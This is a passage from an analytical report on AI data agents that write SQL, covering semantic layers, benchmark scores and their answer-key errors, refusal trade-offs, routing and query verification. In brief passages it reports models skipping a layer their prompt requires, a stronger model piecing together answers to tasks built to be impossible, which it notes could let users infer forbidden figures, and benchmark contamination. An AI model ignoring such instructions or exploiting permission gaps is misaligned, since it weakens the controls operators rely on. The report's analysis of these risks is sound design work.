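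Both versions wrote their own SQL, so the test doesn't compare generated queries with compiled ones. The engineers removed the tools around the semantic layer, but the new agent still depends on the layer itself. The files defining the company's measures, dimensions and joins were written for Cube's engine, and d0 reads them as context. Vercel credits the result to the clear structure and consistent names in these files, and warns that companies with messy, undocumented data will "just get faster bad queries."

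### OpenAI's six layers of context

OpenAI's agent has far more data to search. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. Many tables look alike but differ in some important way, such as whether they include people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 at the time, writes its own SQL, inspects the results and tries again if something looks wrong, for instance if a join returns no rows.

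To choose the right table and filters, the agent draws on six kinds of context:

| Layer | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, links between tables, past queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and their known problems |
| Code | What a table really contains, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex works out from the program that produces it |
| Institutional knowledge | Launches, incidents and official metric definitions from Slack and internal documents |
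| Memory | Corrections saved from earlier conversations |
| Live queries | A direct look at the data when the other layers are missing or out of date |

In one example, a user asked why connector use had dipped in December. The agent replied that the dip wasn't real, because a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November. The usage figures alone would have shown only a fall. In another, the agent couldn't select an experiment's participants until it learned the exact text to filter by, and it saved that text in its memory.

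Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive instructions made the results worse. Questions that look similar often differ in their details, so fixed steps led the agent to take the wrong approach. It did better when the prompt described the goal and let the model decide how to reach it. They also removed some tools because the agent confused the ones with overlapping functions.

This finding supports giving agents more freedom, but it is about instructions in prompts and doesn't show that the model should also choose the formula for revenue. Some instructions about method also remain. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the model is often overconfident and starts its analysis with the first table that seems right, so the prompt includes an instruction to check more sources first. Tang's team also got better results from a small amount of carefully chosen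 context than from a large amount.

The team tests the agent on questions paired with correct queries written by hand. Software runs both the handwritten query and the agent's, and a grader compares the SQL and the results, allowing harmless differences such as an extra column. These tests run continuously to catch any drop in quality, but Xu and colleagues don't publish the scores. Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI later turned the agent into a product and launched it in September 2026 without a published benchmark. The deployment is good evidence that thousands of people find such an agent useful, but it doesn't show how often the answers are right.

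### Anthropic's written knowledge

*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude handles 95% of Anthropic's business data queries with about 95% accuracy.

The accuracy figure seems to come from test questions, and Anthropic warns that such tests don't measure how the agent performs in real use. Staff also have to correct the reference documents for a subject until the agent passes a threshold, initially about 90%, so the documents may fit the test questions unusually well. In daily use, Anthropic counts users' complaints and corrections, but these miss any wrong figure that nobody questions. Anthropic says it has no robust solution to this problem yet.

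On the same tests, Claude's accuracy never exceeded 21% without its skills and rose above 95% with them. Skills are folders of text files that the model reads when it needs them. Here, the files explain what one row of each table represents, which filters every query needs and which of two similar tables to use. Anthropic makes the model and knows how to use it, so a weak model or poor prompting is unlikely to explain the 21%.

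Access to more information didn't have the same effect. The team let the agent search thousands of old SQL files from dashboards, data pipelines and analysts' notebooks, and confirmed that it read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than one point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but it was no more likely to correct itself on these questions than on the others. The old queries became useful only after the team distilled them into reference documents for each subject.

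Distillation may not always help this much. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) compared reference cards distilled from old queries with the queries themselves on 300 questions from the BEAVER benchmark. The cards did no better than the queries, and supplying both gave the highest score. The paper describes its sample as too small to measure such small differences reliably.

Anthropic also tried having a model write the metric definitions from raw tables and query logs. The definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and the agent scored lower with them than with a smaller set curated by people. In MotherDuck's test, a model wrote a text layer that led to a perfect score, but the model had a manual that explained the rules. If a company's logs contain three versions of "active user", a model can describe all three but can't tell which one the company wants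 to use from now on.

Even good documents soon go out of date, so they need upkeep. In one month, accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95% to about 65% because the data kept changing while the skill files stayed the same. The company now keeps the skill files in the same code repository as the data models, and about 90% of changes to the data models include a change to a skill file. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, add that an agent with an outdated file gives wrong answers with full confidence.

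### A requirement written in a prompt

Anthropic also has a compiled semantic layer, which gives the agent the same figures as the company's dashboards. According to Anthropic, its agents are "structurally required (by skill instruction)" to try this layer first. But a skill instruction is text in the prompt, so the model can fail to follow it. The published outline of the skill file calls the layer mandatory and rejects several excuses for skipping it, such as the claim that a question needs a join. Engineers probably wrote these rebuttals because the agent had sometimes skipped the layer when it should have used it.

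The company therefore leaves the calculation of defined metrics to software but relies on a prompt to make the agent use them. Peng and Zhao measure the result by tracking the share of queries that go through the governed data, which they call their most useful number. When the share falls, either a skill file is out of date or people have started asking questions that the definitions don't cover.

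Stronger models may follow this kind of instruction more reliably. *We had to build new evals for Fable*, a June 2026 article by the analytics company Hex, describes Claude Fable 5 as much better than earlier models at starting in the semantic layer, and better at comparing its results with the official figures when it has to use raw data. This supports giving agents more freedom, because a prompt rule that the model nearly always follows may be good enough for routine questions.

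### What the benchmark scores show

Public benchmarks also seem to show rapid progress. On Spider 2.0, whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns, GPT-4o originally solved 10.1% of the tasks and o1-preview 17.1%, according to the benchmark's official page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. Scores on BIRD, which has smaller databases, started higher. The table uses the Snow version of Spider 2.0, which runs on the Snowflake platform.

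| Benchmark | Early result | Best result later | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 13.0% (GPT-4o) | 64.4% (October 2025) | 90.3% (May) |
| BIRD | 54.9% (GPT-4, July 2023) | 71.8% (July 2024) | 80.0% (June) |

Diamos and Farooqui (2025) reported the October 2025 figure for their own system in *Introducing Superalignment for Relational Databases*. The early BIRD scores come from BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The latest score is from a specialised Google system. Bastian (2026), in *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, gives about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 93% for human experts.

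Better models explain only part of the rise on Spider 2.0. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.8% in XLANG Lab's own simple agent, 38.4% in Chat2DB's system and 61.4% in one from the delivery company Meituan. The software and context around the same model therefore made a difference of up to about 36 points. JetBrains' *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) likewise credits a first place on a related test mainly to better context and an enforced workflow.

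Newer results suggest that elaborate workflows are becoming less important. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) tests queries that call AI functions inside a database. A simple agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3% with only a command line, a tool for running SQL and a way to stop. Three specialised text-to-SQL frameworks did no better than this agent when both used the same model. This fits Vercel's experience, although the frameworks were designed for ordinary SQL.

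Coginiti's *Better Models Make Semantic Context Matter More* (2026) summarises a paper from Berkeley and Stanford with a similar result. General coding agents outperformed specialised data agents, but more than 60% of the remaining failures came from the meaning of the data or the agent's environment. Coginiti sells software for managing such meanings, so it has an interest in this conclusion. dbt Labs, another vendor, also expects larger gains from context than from better models.

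### Wrong answers in the answer key

Scores on BIRD, the easier benchmark, have risen slowly since 2024. One likely reason is that many of its reference answers are wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to look for errors in two benchmarks, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in a small official subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public reference queries.

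One BIRD question is about school enrolment from grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. A Spider query for weather within five kilometres of a point swaps the latitude and longitude. The count also includes ambiguous questions, where the reference may be one of several reasonable answers.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to first, while other agents fell by up to nine places. The ranking on the original sample closely matched the full leaderboard (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order). After the corrections, the correlation was only 0.32, so a company choosing from the leaderboard could easily have picked the wrong agent.

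These errors also make the 90.3% on Spider 2.0 hard to interpret. Suppose every fault that Jin and Zhu found changed the result of the query, and that the other questions have the same error rate. A perfect system would then match only 37% of the references. A score of 90% is possible if many of the faults don't change the result or have since been corrected. The benchmark's maintainers updated the reference queries on 29 October 2025, after the audit. They had also released all the expected results for self-testing in December 2024, so some systems may have learned to reproduce the errors.

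The models' training data may also have included the test questions. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) gave models the first 60% of each question it took from the original Spider test and asked for the rest. The model that did best at this reproduced the missing text almost word for word.

### A private benchmark with low scores

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this problem by using private data warehouses and queries based on real users' logs. Its databases have about 100 tables on average, compared with seven in BIRD, and a typical reference query is more than eight times as long. The current version of the paper includes models from late 2025. The best system used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and answered 11.4% of the questions correctly, while the same method with GPT-5.2 answered 10.8%. GPT-5.2 reached 30.1% when it also received the right tables, joins,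 columns and business rules, and a breakdown of the question into parts.

Missing business knowledge is only part of the problem. Writing long queries with many joins was harder. Averaged over seven models, the strongest method correctly answered 32.0% of the simple questions that needed business knowledge, but only 7.2% of the complex questions that didn't. Stronger models should get better at writing such queries, and later models may already have, but the only 2026 BEAVER result described here, the study of reference cards, also used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

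### The newest models

These scores don't include the leading models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), which appear to have no published results on the three benchmarks. The closest evidence is from August and September, when two analytics companies tested slightly older models on more realistic work.

Brown, who works at the database company ClickHouse, tested 28 models on 201 questions that employees had asked the company's own agent. The agents had to find the right tables themselves in an artificial copy of the company's warehouse. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. Queries that failed to run had almost disappeared, which shows progress in writing SQL. For most models, a wrong plan caused 53% to 82% of failures. Fable planned better than the other leading models, but 28% of its failures came from choosing the wrong data, such as the wrong field or grain.

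The true accuracy of the best models could be higher than measured. Nobody knew the correct answers in advance, so Brown had three older models answer every question and accepted as correct any result that at least two of them agreed on. If two of them made the same mistake, a better model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

In Hex's *Introducing DataBench*, Claude Fable 5 passed 85 of 100 tasks set in an invented office-supplies company with deliberately messy data. The models handled many of the data problems well. For example, someone had renamed the sales channel "mobile" to "mobile_app" without updating old records, so mobile orders appeared to collapse. The model found the change and corrected the trend in 31 of 32 runs. Across all models, the average was 75% on questions with a definite answer and 54% on tasks with an obvious but wrong solution.

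Hex found that only Fable 5 improved consistently with more effort. Several others did worse at their highest effort settings because further reasoning led them to abandon a simple correct answer.

Repeatability is also still a problem. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test in which models analysed spreadsheets and documents to answer 80 questions, five times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got only 54% of the questions right on all five attempts. The test didn't use databases, but a finance team that asks for the same figure every month would also be concerned about repeatability.

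### What a better model can supply

These results allow a rough division between the gaps that a stronger model can fill and those that it can't.

| What the agent needs | Example | Can a stronger model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound SQL | A join that doesn't multiply rows | Increasingly |
| A fact that the data reveal | A sales channel has a new name | Often |
| A rule written down elsewhere | A filter in the code that builds a table | Yes, if it can find and read the rule |
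| A choice that nobody has recorded | Whether "active users" includes free trials | No, someone has to decide |
| The user's permissions | Which regions a manager may see | No, they must come from an access system |

Better SQL weakens the argument for compiled metrics. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the fixed layer led generated queries by nine points because the model's SQL was sound only 90% of the time. If a stronger model raises that to 99%, the lead shrinks to one point. In Ye's test, ready-made views also led looked-up definitions by much less with the strongest model than with the weakest.

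Better search helps too, because much of what looks like missing information is written down somewhere. *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent guess what a column means and then run small queries to test the guess. With a strong model, this improved results by as much as 18 points. OpenAI goes further by having Codex read the code behind each table. The shop's rule about open orders isn't in its schema, but an agent could find it in the program that produces the monthly revenue report.

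Search works less well when the sources disagree. Hex's invented company has five columns that could plausibly be called revenue, and finance, marketing and operations use different ones. The semantic layer's default is a valid kind of revenue, but it isn't what finance means by "booked". A strong model may find a note that explains this. If there is no such note, even a stronger model can't find a decision the company never made, though it can list the options and ask.

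Sometimes the data don't exist either. Hex reports that a mathematician used GPT-5.6 to make a breakthrough on a conjecture that had puzzled experts for 30 years. But in Hex's own test, a model asked whether a marketing campaign had been worth the money confidently answered no, although the company had never collected the data needed to tell. Reasoning could settle the conjecture, which was a precise problem, but it couldn't supply the missing campaign data.

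### Permissions don't depend on intelligence

OpenAI trusts its model to choose tables and write SQL, but not to decide who may see the results. The agent always connects with the employee's own access token, so the database rejects any query the employee couldn't run directly. It can write data only to a temporary test area that OpenAI regularly wipes. Tang described such measures to VentureBeat as "dumb guardrails". They work the same way whichever model the agent uses.

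Peng and Zhao explain that Anthropic's Slack agent, by contrast, uses a single service account for everyone and has no row-level security for individual users. Anyone who can mention the agent in a channel can ask about any data the account can read. The company therefore limits the account to governed tables, and the warehouse hides columns with personal data from it. Only members of the data team may add the agent to a channel, because doing so gives everyone in the channel the same access.

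With a shared account, even a perfect model couldn't enforce the rule for the West manager unless it knew who was asking and what that person was allowed to see. A stronger model may also be better at exploiting gaps in the rules. While building DataBench, Hex had to change five tasks it had designed to be impossible, because Fable 5 kept finding correct answers by piecing together accounting records. The same skill could help a user infer forbidden figures from permitted ones, so a company that upgrades its agent may have to tighten its permissions.

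## What does restricting the agent cost?

An agent that can use only defined metrics will sometimes refuse a question even though the database contains the data to answer it. Agrawal accepts this drawback. How often it happens depends on which queries the interface supports and what users ask.

### Counting the possible reports

Suppose a shop defines 20 metrics, such as revenue and return rate, and builds one tool for each. Each tool returns its metric for any period the agent specifies. The agent can then produce 20 different reports, not counting differences in dates.

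A compiled layer could use the same 20 metrics and add ten dimensions, such as region, product and supplier. The model can then request each metric as a single total, broken down by one dimension (ten ways) or by two (45 ways). That makes 56 reports per metric, or 1,120 in all. If each dimension has five values and the model can also filter a report to one of them, each report has 51 versions (50 filtered and one unfiltered), for a total of 57,120. Some are useless, such as revenue by region for one region only, but engineers write only 30 definitions to get them all. With fixed tools, they would need 1,120 tools for the unfiltered reports alone, or they could add inputs to each tool until it resembled a compiled layer.

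A compiled layer has limits too. *Conditional Governance*, an article by the analytics software company Holistics, gives three examples of questions that can exceed them: comparisons between periods, ratios that mix different grains, and aggregates of other aggregates.

Even a large set of possible reports may not include the one a user wants. MetricFlow could answer eight of the 11 insurance questions on the original tables, and Ye's views covered 53% of the hard payment questions. Snowflake reports a much lower figure from real use. Its *Routing Mode for Cortex Analyst* describes a question-answering service that tries the customer's defined metrics first, and only about 10% of queries end up using them. That may be because many customers have defined few metrics, and Snowflake says the share varies with how much the definitions cover. The 10% also excludes questions for which the model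 failed to write a valid request in time.

Coverage could rise quickly if people keep asking the same things. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted the requests in one Alibaba Cloud traffic record into 224 groups, and the ten largest groups made up 80.2% of the requests. Those requests were about managing cloud services, though, and questions about business data may be more varied.

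### When a refusal beats a guess

Whether low coverage matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a restricted agent answers 80% of questions and gets 92.2% of those right (the figure from the earlier example, which used invented probabilities), while a free agent answers every question and gets 85% right.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted agent | 73.8 | 6.2 | 20 |
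| Free agent | 85 | 15 | 0 |

If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*L*, the average value per question is 0.738 − 0.062*L* for the restricted agent and 0.85 − 0.15*L* for the free one. The two are equal when *L* is about 1.3. So the free agent is better if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, as it might when someone is looking for ideas for a marketing campaign. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the restricted agent scores 0.55 and the free one 0.40.

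The threshold moves a long way with coverage:

| Coverage | The restricted agent is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 (it is always better) |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 |

Above about 92% coverage, the restricted agent gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice however harmful an error is. However low coverage is, the threshold never rises above 5.7, because at that point the free agent's errors cancel out all its right answers, and above it the company would do better with no agent.

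A better model raises the threshold. If the free agent's accuracy rose to 90% and nothing else changed, the restricted agent with 80% coverage would be better only when *L* exceeded 4.3. At 94%, the free agent would give fewer wrong answers than the restricted one and would be better at any *L*.

Researchers score text-to-SQL systems in nearly the same way. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 for a right answer or for refusing a question the database can't answer, 0 for refusing a question it can answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 50%. The paper tests 14 methods on four sets of questions. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results beat 50%, and the better of the two was 51.4%. Current models would do better, and most companies get fewer unanswerable questions. But a penalty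 of 10 isn't extreme. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), which describes a contest on hospital records, calls it "moderately rigorous".

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that a refusal has no downside. The user still needs the figure and may wait two days for an analyst, so the real threshold is higher than the one in the table.

### Too many tools to choose from

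A company that relies on fixed tools can increase its coverage by adding more of them, but the model then has more descriptions to read. At PayPal, all the tool descriptions together took up 140,200 tokens, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). That is 70% of a 200,000-token prompt before the user has asked anything. PayPal's descriptions are short, under 100 tokens per tool. At 100 tokens each, the shop's 20 metric tools would need only 2,000 tokens, but 1,120 tools would need 112,000. Longer descriptions fill the prompt with far fewer tools. At Alibaba Cloud, 120 network tools took more than 166,000 tokens with some models.

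The model also makes more mistakes with a longer list of tools. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models each lost about ten percentage points when the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get significantly worse once it has 30 to 50 tools. A large company could easily have more metrics than that.

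The usual remedy is to let the agent search for tools, so it reads only a few descriptions per question. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that this cut token use by 85%. In the company's own tests with large tool sets, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5. At Alibaba Cloud, choosing from a shortlist of 15 tools instead of 372 cut average token use from about 506,000 to 21,000 and average time from 56 seconds to 6.

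Search doesn't help the model tell similar tools apart. When Li and colleagues searched 3,616 tools, the right one was among the 15 results 98.2% of the time, but the model chose it only 81.6% of the time, so in about one case in six it didn't pick the right tool even though the search had found it. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific calculation tools, found that near-duplicates can keep the right tool out of the search results and can confuse the model even when the search finds it. Metrics are especially prone to this problem, because a registry may well contain gross revenue, net revenue and booked revenue. A compiled layer has the same weakness, because the model still has to choose among the metric names.

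Another remedy is code execution, in which the agent writes a short script that calls several tools and returns only the final result, so the intermediate data never enter the prompt. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) combined code execution with tool search and compared the combination with listing every tool in the prompt. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on ten tasks.

| Tools | Full list: tasks solved | Full list: tokens per task | Search and code: tasks solved | Search and code: tokens per task |
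|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 | 16,076 | 10 | 4,112 |
| 200 | 8 | 148,047 | 10 | 7,766 |
| 2,000 | 0 (list too long) | – | 9 | 11,942 |

Ten tasks are too few to compare success rates closely, but the difference in token use is clear. In a larger test with 42 tools and 119 tasks, search and code raised Qwen's success rate from 86% to 99% and raised the rate of Nemotron, a weaker model, from 36% to 56%. A third model, Gemma, showed no clear gain.

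When Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returned, the success rate fell from 89% to 66% with Gemma and from 56% to 16% with Nemotron, but it hardly changed with Qwen. A metric registry can supply these descriptions with little effort, for example through the `returns` line in the earlier sample entry.

For metrics, however, code execution brings back some of the errors that the restriction prevented. A script can average seven daily crash rates to get a weekly rate, which can be wrong even though every number from the tools is correct. A company that allows such scripts should supply the weekly rate as a separate metric.

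### Who looks after the definitions?

Every added metric also needs someone to write it, approve it and keep it up to date. According to Snowflake, writing a good set of definitions is "deceptively difficult" because a missing description doesn't produce an error message like the ones programmers get. Analysts discover the gap only when the agent fails to give a useful answer, then reword the definitions and test again. Anthropic found that its agent's accuracy dropped by 30 points in a month because nobody had updated the files.

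Software can do some of this work. Another Snowflake feature monitors the queries people run and suggests changes to the definitions. For example, if a company launches a "Pro" subscription and new queries start to filter for it, the feature suggests adding that filter. But past queries can't show which rule the company wants, so someone who knows the rule still has to approve each suggestion.

LinkedIn spreads the work of documenting its data among many people. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's chatbot, which writes its own SQL for more than 300 users a week. The owner of each dataset marks which columns are metrics, and the company certifies the tables it recommends. Users can add explanations of the data in the chat window. The chatbot can use these immediately, while it refreshes most other information only weekly.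 This speeds up corrections, but it could also spread mistaken explanations.

Departments may also disagree about what a word means. dbt Labs describes a company where marketing, sales and engineering each define "account" differently. At LinkedIn, the notifications and search teams define "click-through rate" differently. To handle this, LinkedIn's chatbot sets each user's product area based on their place in the organisation chart, and users can change the setting.

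A default like this suits questions within one team but is risky for a company-wide report, because two managers could ask for "the click-through rate", get 4% and 30%, and put both figures in the same presentation. Separate names, such as `notification_click_rate` and `search_click_rate`, would make the difference visible. If the board wants a single figure, someone with authority over both teams has to choose the formula, and a data engineer usually doesn't have that authority. These arguments are based on how organisations work, and there is little evidence on which arrangement settles disputes best.

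Critics also commonly warn that users refused by a restricted agent will turn to old spreadsheets or public chatbots. This is plausible, but there are no good measurements of how often it happens. Suppose all 20 refused users in the earlier example go elsewhere, and 40% of them get a wrong figure. That adds 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a total of 85.8 right and 14.2 wrong, almost the same as the free agent. The company would lose nearly all the benefit of the restriction, and a fifth of its figures would come from sources with no log, no approved definition and perhaps no access control.

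### What a newsroom gained from flexibility

People exploring data probably run into refusals more often, because each answer suggests another question. Yousuf, Laxman and colleagues (2026), in *DataWeave*, recorded this kind of follow-up questioning among 18 users at *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper about universities, as they worked with US government data on thousands of colleges. Nearly half of the 298 sessions went beyond a single step, and two thirds of the moves between steps refined the previous question. If an agent had an 80% chance of covering each question, independently of the others, only 51% of three-question investigations would finish without a refusal. In practice, later questions tend to be more specific, so a list of metrics is less likely to cover them.

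DataWeave has always written its own queries, but it used to interpret the question, find the relevant columns, make a plan, write the code and run it in a fixed order. In the current version, an agent decides when to look up columns, plan and try again. Yousuf and colleagues tested an earlier prototype and two versions of the agent on questions with published answers, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the published one.

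| | Earlier prototype | Agent | Agent with added retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct | 7.0% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Median time | 28.4 seconds | 18.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds |
| Average cost per question | $0.060 | $0.033 | $0.0065 |

The prototype answered questions about only the five most recent years, while the agents' questions covered 20. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, but other parts of the system may have changed along with the order of the steps. The costs come from different accounting systems, so they are only roughly comparable. The prototype also had no approved metrics, so the test shows the benefit of letting the agent choose its steps, but not whether it should also choose the formula.

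Yousuf and colleagues even put part of the formula in the test prompt. The published totals count only active colleges that take part in federal student aid and are in the 50 states or the District of Columbia, and the test prompt included this rule. The prompt in the journalists' version doesn't include it, so a journalist who didn't add it could get a different total from the same agent.

Yousuf and colleagues found that this flexibility made the agent's search through the columns broader and less predictable, and that the amount of computing a question needed depended more on the route the agent took. They kept fixed limits on the agent: it can only read data, its results have a maximum size, its retries are limited, and the system saves every query. Journalists regularly inspected the queries before accepting a result, which matters because more than a quarter of the test answers were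 wrong.

### Governed metrics first, labelled queries for the rest

A company can also combine the two kinds of agent, which is called routing. Software first tries to answer with an approved metric, and if none fits, the model writes a query. In the earlier example, the restricted agent would answer its 80 questions and the free agent would take the other 20. If the free agent is still right 85% of the time on those, the combination gives 90.8 right answers and 9.2 wrong ones. That beats the free agent alone however harmful a wrong answer is, and it beats the restricted agent as long as *L* is below 5.7.

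The leftover questions are probably harder than average, though. If the free agent gets only 60% of them right, the combination gives 85.8 right answers and 14.2 wrong ones, and refusing the leftover questions is better once *L* exceeds 1.5. These totals are the same as when refused users went to unofficial sources. If users would do that anyway, the company does no worse by answering them itself, and it keeps the log and the access controls.

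Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Routing Mode (Preview)* (2025) announces a service in which the model first tries to write a valid request for defined metrics. If it can't do so within a time limit, it writes ordinary SQL on the underlying tables. Access permissions apply on both routes. Because of the time limit, the same question could in principle take different routes on different days and return different figures.

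Holistics objects to routing that happens without the user's knowledge. If the first ten answers use approved definitions, the user will assume the eleventh does too, even when the model has made up its own formula. Holistics sells a competing product, but the objection is sound, especially if only one query in ten uses the approved definitions.

The answer should therefore show which route the query took. One reply might read "Service revenue, approved definition, version 3: $1.6 million". Another might read "No approved metric for this. The figure of $240,000 comes from a new query that counts warranty work on closed orders only." The second label also states the assumption the user is most likely to want to correct. Software should attach the label, because it can track which route the query took and a model could leave the label out. A label reduces the harm from a wrong answer only if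 people read it and check the figure before using it, and users in a hurry may not.

The company can also use the log of generated queries to decide which metrics to define next. Snowflake advises customers to expand their definitions over time so that fewer questions need ordinary SQL. If 30 people a month ask for revenue from warranty work, an analyst can check the query once, agree on the formula with the finance team and add it to the registry. Maintaining a definition is rarely worthwhile for a question that one person asks once.

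## Can generated queries be checked instead of forbidden?

A label warns the user that nobody has approved a query, but the figure may still be wrong. A company could instead let the model write any query and have software check the work before anyone sees the result. GROUND's validator does this by comparing each query with approved definitions. Other checks need less preparation or offer stronger proof, but each misses some kinds of error.

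### Checking the grain before a query runs

Karayannidis (2026), in *Pipeline Denotational Design*, proposes a way to detect fan-out joins without reading any data. The method is meant for data pipelines, the programs that clean, combine and store data for later use. Engineers declare each table's grain as the set of columns that identifies one row, and fixed rules give the grain after every step. Filtering leaves the grain unchanged, and grouping sets it to the grouping columns. Joining two tables on the columns *J* gives

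*G = G₁ ∪ (G₂ − J)*,

which is the first table's grain plus any columns of the second table's grain that aren't in the join.

Suppose one table holds revenue by customer, date and sales channel, and another holds units sold by customer, date and product. An agent joins them on customer and date to report both totals. By the rule, each row of the joined table represents one combination of customer, date, channel and product, which is more detailed than a row in either original table. Each revenue figure is repeated for every product, and each units figure for every channel, so both totals are too high. A test on a small sample could easily miss this, because a customer who buys one product through one channel on a given date produces only one joined row.

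The agent's query groups the joined rows by customer and date, so the final result has the grain the user wanted. Karayannidis's theorem on grain compares only the final grain with the intended one, so this query would pass. To catch the error, a checker also has to compare the grain just before the sum with the grain of the column being summed. The proposed design language helps because its default join lets each row of the first table match at most one row of the second, but an engineer or agent can still choose a join without that restriction.

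The method also covers tables that keep old versions of a record, such as a customer's past addresses. A design that treats such a table as having one row per customer fails the check unless it first selects the current version of each record.

Karayannidis works through two real bugs of this kind. In one, a source system sent the complete list of lines for an order in every file. The code kept the latest copy of each line, so when a line was removed from the order and stopped arriving, the code never deleted it. Experienced engineers made both mistakes, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 when it had the written requirements and the schemas but no formal design. There are no measured results yet, but Karayannidis plans five case studies comparing pipelines built with and without the method.

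The order bug also shows how much the check depends on the description of the data. The correct design treats each file as a new version of the whole order. If an engineer instead describes the lines as independent events, the faulty design passes the check.

Karayannidis objects that a semantic layer shows only that a query is well formed, not that it "computes the intended number". This is a fair criticism of the context form, since Omni's coding agent read a warning about a join and wrote the join anyway. The objection is less convincing against a compiling engine such as MetricFlow, which rejects fan-out joins. MetricFlow relies on the keys that engineers declare, but so does Karayannidis's grain check. The objection also applies to that check, because a revenue query can have the correct grain and still omit the closed-orders filter.

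In principle, the rules cover a data agent's queries, since a single query is a pipeline with one step, but Karayannidis describes the checker for queries over semantic layers as ongoing work. The current pipeline checker is a skill for Claude that produces "AI-reviewed evidence", which is weaker than a proof. A stricter version uses Agda and Lean, languages in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but it doesn't yet cover all the operations.

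### Running a second query to confirm a figure

Software can also check a figure after calculating it. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a commercial system that needs no prepared metrics. When a customer connects its data, an agent explores the tables and writes reports before anyone asks a question. The agent uses a folder of expert guidance, such as one for chartered accountants, to decide what to report.

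Each figure in a report comes with an evidence query, a separate piece of SQL that should give the same number. Ordinary software runs the evidence query and compares the two results. If they differ by more than 1%, the system hides that part of the report.

This catches numbers that the agent invented, copied wrongly or took from the wrong column. It can't catch an error that both queries share, which is a serious gap because the same agent writes both. If the agent hasn't been given the shop's rule that only closed orders count, both queries return 380 instead of 300, and the figure passes.

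Singh and Sharma acknowledge that the check establishes "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness", and that their system gives up the approved business definitions a metric layer would supply. As future work, they suggest feeding an existing metric layer into the system.

The tolerance is also too loose for some uses. A bank's figure for its £2.4 billion of loans to property developers could be £24 million out and still pass, though a company can set a stricter limit.

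The system also tests joins on the data. It accepts a join if the second column has no duplicates and contains at least half of the distinct values in the first. The uniqueness rule prevents fan-out. The 50% rule is more lenient because real data often has gaps. However, a join that drops unmatched rows could lose a large share of the orders and make the total too low.

The evidence comes from one customer with ten tables. The system found 22 joins and produced seven reports and about 30 suggested questions. Nobody compared the joins or figures with independently known answers, and Singh and Sharma don't report how many figures the check removed. The trial shows that the process runs from start to finish, but not that its figures are right.

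### Generating the code once

A company can also move the model's work to an earlier stage, when people have time to test it. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write a short function, usually 20 to 50 lines, inside a template that engineers have already tested. The code then goes through four stages:

1. A security scan looks for dangerous operations.
2. Standard programming tools check the syntax and data types.
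3. The code runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment.
4. Software compares the outputs with known correct answers.

If the code fails a stage, the model tries again with the error message. Code that passes all four stages goes into use, and from then on no model decides which step comes next. The code may still call a model for a narrow task. In one example, a model extracts a patient's diagnosis and body mass index from a doctor's notes, and fixed code decides whether the insurer will pay for a drug.

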